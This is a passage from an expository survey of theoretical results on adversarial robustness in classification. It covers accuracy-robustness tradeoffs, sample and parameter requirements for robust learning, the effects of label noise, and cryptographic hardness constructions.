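Robust accuracy also cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so on these data its maximum is 95 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate reaches this maximum. With unlimited data and η of at least 4/√d, minimising the standard loss of a linear support vector machine gives more than 99 per cent ordinary accuracy but less than 1 per cent robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives 95 per cent for both, for any attack size below 1. Standard training therefore loses nearly all of the robust accuracy that the data allow.

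Two overlapping Gaussian classes can also create a conflict. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the most robust classifier for classes with means μ and −μ, noise of variance 1 in every direction, and ℓ2 perturbations of size ε below ‖μ‖. This classifier is the same as the most accurate one for the problem with each mean moved a distance ε towards the other. If ε is at least ‖μ‖, the attacker can make the means coincide, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy than one that always chooses the larger class.

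When the classes are equally common, the best boundary lies halfway between the means with or without the attack, so there is no conflict. (Unequal noise can create one, as in the earlier example with μ = (3, 0.3).) When one class is rarer, the best boundary lies closer to its mean, and the attack moves it further in that direction. For example, let ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and let 20 per cent of inputs belong to class +1. Measuring positions along μ gives:

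| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, boundary at 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Most robust, boundary at 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always answers −1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The classifier that is most accurate without an attack does worse under attack than one that ignores its input. A deeper network would not help, because for any classifier, some linear classifier does at least as well both with and without the attack. Dobriban and colleagues prove this using the fact that, among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction.

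### When a robust classifier must exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, study which distributions allow a robust classifier. For inputs in the unit ball in n dimensions, they prove that if some classifier has robust error at most δ against perturbations of size ε, then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

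The set consists of the points in the region at least ε from its edge. In high dimensions, removing a layer of thickness ε removes almost all of a region's volume. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, at most about 10⁻¹³³ of the volume remains.

This condition is weaker than it looks, because Pal and colleagues assume that perturbed inputs stay inside the unit ball. The data therefore lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which already takes up less than e^(−nε) of the unit ball's volume. Concentration in a small volume also doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could concentrate on the same set.

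The condition becomes sufficient if the classes are also separated. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a fraction δ of its inputs, and at most a fraction γ of its inputs lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust error at most δ + γ. It assigns each class all points within ε of that class's set, except where these regions overlap. For two thin slabs that cross at right angles in the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, one for each class, the robust error is at most about 2ε, because only inputs near the crossing are vulnerable. For clusters whose centers are perpendicular and have norm 1, the corresponding limit on the radius is √2/2.

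The theorem also explains why robust classifiers can exist despite earlier proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable on a high-dimensional sphere. Those proofs are informative only if the density of each class has no high peaks. The theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but in general gives no method for finding it from examples.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

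*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a distribution on which a robust classifier exists but no learner can find it from a small training set. The two classes are Gaussians in d dimensions with means θ and −θ, where θ has norm √d, and the standard deviation in every coordinate is of order d^(1/4). One labelled example (x, y) is enough for 99 per cent accuracy, using the linear classifier with weights yx. For ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size ε up to ¼, a linear classifier whose weights are the average of yx over order ε²√d examples reaches 99 per cent robust accuracy. With fewer than order ε²√d/log d examples, no learner can achieve robust accuracy much better than chance.

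The lower bound comes from how little a few examples reveal about θ. Suppose each coordinate of θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of a coordinate is typically about √n/σ in size, and the rest of θ remains unknown. An attacker who subtracts y times this estimate from a new input removes everything the learner knows about the difference between the classes. The attacker can do this only if every coordinate of the estimate is smaller than ε, which is likely when n is below order ε²σ²/log d.

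In practice, robust learning can need only a few more examples than ordinary learning. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1. The classifier learned from one example has an ordinary error of about 0.004 per cent, but its error under perturbations of size ¼ is about 50 per cent. Two examples lower this robust error to about 7 per cent, and four lower it to about 0.03 per cent. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives a constant for the lower bound. With that constant, the bound rules out robust learning from one example at this perturbation size only when d is above about 4 million.

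Dan and colleagues showed that the extra data is needed because the attack reduces the separation between the classes. Let r be the distance between the means, measured relative to the noise, after the attacker moves them as close together as possible. An efficient estimator has robust error within order e^(−r²/8)·d/n of the best possible, up to lower-order factors in r, and no estimator can improve on this rate. Without an attack, the same formula applies with the original distance.

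The number of examples needed for robustness can also depend on the architecture. Schmidt and colleagues study inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, with each coordinate only slightly more likely to match its class than not. A linear classifier can again need about √d examples, up to logarithms, to be robust. But replacing each coordinate by its sign first undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough. In their experiments on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, adding such a threshold to the network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed.

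### Unlabelled data fills the gap

The additional examples do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues train a first classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label many unlabelled inputs, and average those inputs after multiplying each by its estimated label. If the first classifier is wrong a third of the time, correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the average retains about a third of θ while the noise shrinks. The method needs as many labels as learning for ordinary accuracy does, and the number of inputs it needs is within a constant factor of the number for fully labelled training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves a similar result.

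Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, instead find the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to the line through θ and −θ. They then use a single labelled example to determine which end belongs to class +1. Their theorem requires order d unlabelled inputs rather than order √d.

The idea also worked on images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set and reached 62.5 per cent robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, compared with 55.4 per cent for the adversarial training method they built on. Standard training with the same added images gave zero robust accuracy. The images also raised certified robustness to ℓ2 perturbations when training used random noise instead of an attack.

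According to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), the hardest distributions for a given class of classifiers require no more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with the gap Schmidt and colleagues found, because ordinary learning is unusually easy in their example. Linear classifiers in d dimensions need on the order of d examples on the hardest distributions, well above the √d that robust learning needs in that example.

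The worst-case theorem leaves open how much computation the learner needs. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) studies bagging, which trains classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their votes. Some learners can access the class only through an oracle, a procedure that returns classifiers from the class. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of oracle calls these learners need, however many examples they have.

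*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a class of classifiers for which learning to resist nearly all perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning, but learning to resist every perturbation takes more. An attacker who searches for the worst perturbation can still defeat a classifier that resists only nearly all of them.

### Fitting wrong labels

A network that fits a mislabelled training example gives the wrong answer at that point. Any new input that an attack can move to that point is then vulnerable, even if the network is right everywhere else.

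Suppose the inputs fall into 1,000 equally likely clumps, each small enough for an attacker to move between any two points in it, and 1 per cent of the training labels are wrong. If the network fits every label, one wrong label makes its whole clump vulnerable. About 63 per cent of clumps contain at least one wrong label with 100,000 training examples, and more than 99 per cent do with 500,000. Ordinary accuracy can stay close to 100 per cent, because the network needs to be wrong only in a tiny region around each mislabelled example.

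Overfitting is called benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly but still predicts well on new inputs. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues identify label noise as one cause of adversarial examples. They found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR, and adversarially trained networks did not fit some of them. But removing the wrong labels was not enough to make standard training robust. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) is also about overfitting that is harmless on unperturbed inputs but harmful under attack.

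*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues. In its experiments, the labeling mistakes that human annotators make reduced robustness less than label noise spread uniformly at random.

Fitting wrong labels does not always destroy robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible robust error under moderate perturbations. Their data come from a mixture of two noisy classes in high dimensions, where training examples are usually far from one another and from new inputs, so fitting one wrong label need not affect many other predictions. The clump example requires enough data that most new inputs lie near a wrongly labeled example.

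A different training method can avoid this failure, unlike one caused by a shortage of data. In the clump example, a learner would be robust if it stopped before fitting the wrong labels, or if it gave each clump its majority label.

### Too few parameters

Even with enough data, a network may be too small to fit it smoothly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting n noisily labeled points in d dimensions with a function of bounded slope requires on the order of nd parameters. Without this bound, about n can be enough.

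For inputs of norm 1, let L be the largest rate at which the output changes with the input. With p parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem gives

L ≥ √(nd/p).

Networks that fit the data with p = n therefore have a slope of at least √d somewhere, so an output of 1 guarantees a radius of only about 1/√d. With p = nd, the theorem allows a slope that does not grow with the dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million.

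The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network's training error is below the noise level, so the network has fitted part of the noise. It also assumes that every function with a small slope is nearly constant on most inputs. This holds for inputs spread over a high-dimensional sphere, for Gaussian inputs, and for mixtures of a limited number of such components. The weights must not be extremely large, and small changes in them must not change the output too much.

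The proof works by counting functions. On these inputs, the output of a function with slope L stays within about L/√d of its average, so one fixed function of this kind fits n noisy labels with probability about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to fit. Gao and colleagues' capacity bound for robustly fitting well-separated data is also of order nd.

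The law describes a necessary condition, so having enough parameters does not guarantee that a network is robust. Frei and colleagues' theorem on perpendicular clusters holds for ReLU networks of any width, so adding neurons does not prevent that failure. Extra parameters do not prevent fragility in Bombari and colleagues' random-features model either. A network can also have a steep slope somewhere without being fragile at typical inputs.

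### Too little computation

Even with enough data and a large enough network, a learner may be unable to find the robust classifier in a reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues construct data in which the two classes differ only along k unknown directions of a d-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, the two classes are concentrated on separate sets of points, but both match a standard Gaussian in their first m moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on). In all other directions, both classes are exactly Gaussian.

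The inputs have norm of order √d, and the classes are about √(k/m) apart because the small differences along the k directions add up. Trying every candidate subspace would identify the right one from order d examples. But a learner that uses estimated averages detects almost no difference between the classes unless it already takes those averages within the right subspace.

Bubeck and colleagues then add one coordinate, equal to 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to label every unperturbed input correctly. But an attacker who can perturb inputs by more than ρ can hide the difference, so a robust learner still has to find the hidden directions. This takes exponentially many averages over the data, even if each is accurate to an exponentially small error. The theorem covers gradient descent when it uses the data only through such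 averages, and most other learning methods in common use. It does not cover nearest-neighbour classification, for example, but Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for every efficient algorithm.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* builds tasks that are hard for every efficient algorithm, under a standard assumption from cryptography. The simplest construction uses a pseudorandom function F, which takes a string of bits x and a secret key and returns one bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. The construction has three steps:

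1. Draw a random string x. For class 0, append F(x). For class 1, append the opposite bit.
2. Encode the result with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover the original even after an attacker has flipped many of them.
3. Put the class label, as a single bit, in front of the encoded string.

An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit. If an attacker erases that bit, the learner has to predict F(x) without the key, and it can do no better than guessing. Someone who knows the key can decode the string, compute F(x) and recover the class. This procedure is a fast classifier that withstands changes to a fixed fraction of the bits, one in eight in the paper's theorem.

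The data are sufficient here too. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 300 examples almost certainly leave only the right 256-bit key. But finding it by trial could require testing up to 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 10⁷⁷. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

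### How artificial are the hard tasks?

In both constructions, the designer adds a feature that is easy to learn but fragile to a problem chosen for its difficulty. Nothing suggests that photographs contain encrypted labels, and Bubeck and colleagues call the lack of a hardness proof for natural distributions the most important gap in their argument.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* also gives a more natural task, distinguishing the codewords of a random linear code from the same codewords with every bit flipped. The learner can even generate new examples of both classes, and the attacker only has to flip a small number of randomly chosen bits. The task is hard if a well-known conjecture about decoding noisy linear codes is true.

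The paper also proves a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn yields a one-way function. If the task has some further properties, it yields a weak form of public-key encryption. The researchers would find it surprising if image recognition produced cryptography, so they suggest that natural tasks may have efficient robust learners that haven't been discovered yet. But the converse counts a task as hard only if one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, so a natural task could still be hard in a weaker sense, with a different attack for each learner.

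Simple rules can also be hard to learn robustly. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) studies rules that output yes when every bit in a chosen set is 1, and determines how strong an attacker must be to prevent a learner from learning them robustly under certain distributions. It defines a learned rule as robust if it matches the true rule at every point near an input, and suggests that this definition may be too strict.

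### Gaussian inputs: almost no extra cost

For Gaussian inputs, robustness adds little to the computing time. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) considers standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, which have norm about √d, with arbitrary labels. The learner is compared with all classifiers for which, at every r, an input has probability at most Kr of lying within r of the decision boundary. The learned classifier's ordinary error is within ε of the best in this class, and the share of inputs within r of its own boundary is at most of order Kr.

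When Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is d raised to a power of about K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound that holds for algorithms that learn from estimated averages, even those that ignore robustness. The running time is consistent with the result of Bubeck and colleagues because their data are not Gaussian along the hidden directions.

The usual algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts with its sign, but that polynomial can put many inputs close to the decision boundary. Penalising its largest change within distance r would help, but computing that change exactly is intractable in general. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra variable a stands for distance, and require Q to increase with a at least as fast as it can change with x. Then Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, r) for every x′ within distance r of x, so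 a perturbation of that size can change Q(x, 0) by at most Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r). Because the algorithm enforces the requirement only on average, it smooths Q before using these bounds.

The training examples contain no information about distances to the boundary, but the requirement on Q supplies the necessary limits. This requirement is also convex, so the optimisation avoids the poor solutions that can trap gradient descent on a neural network. The method is still far from practical, since its running time is about d¹⁰⁰ when K = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring all constants and logarithms.
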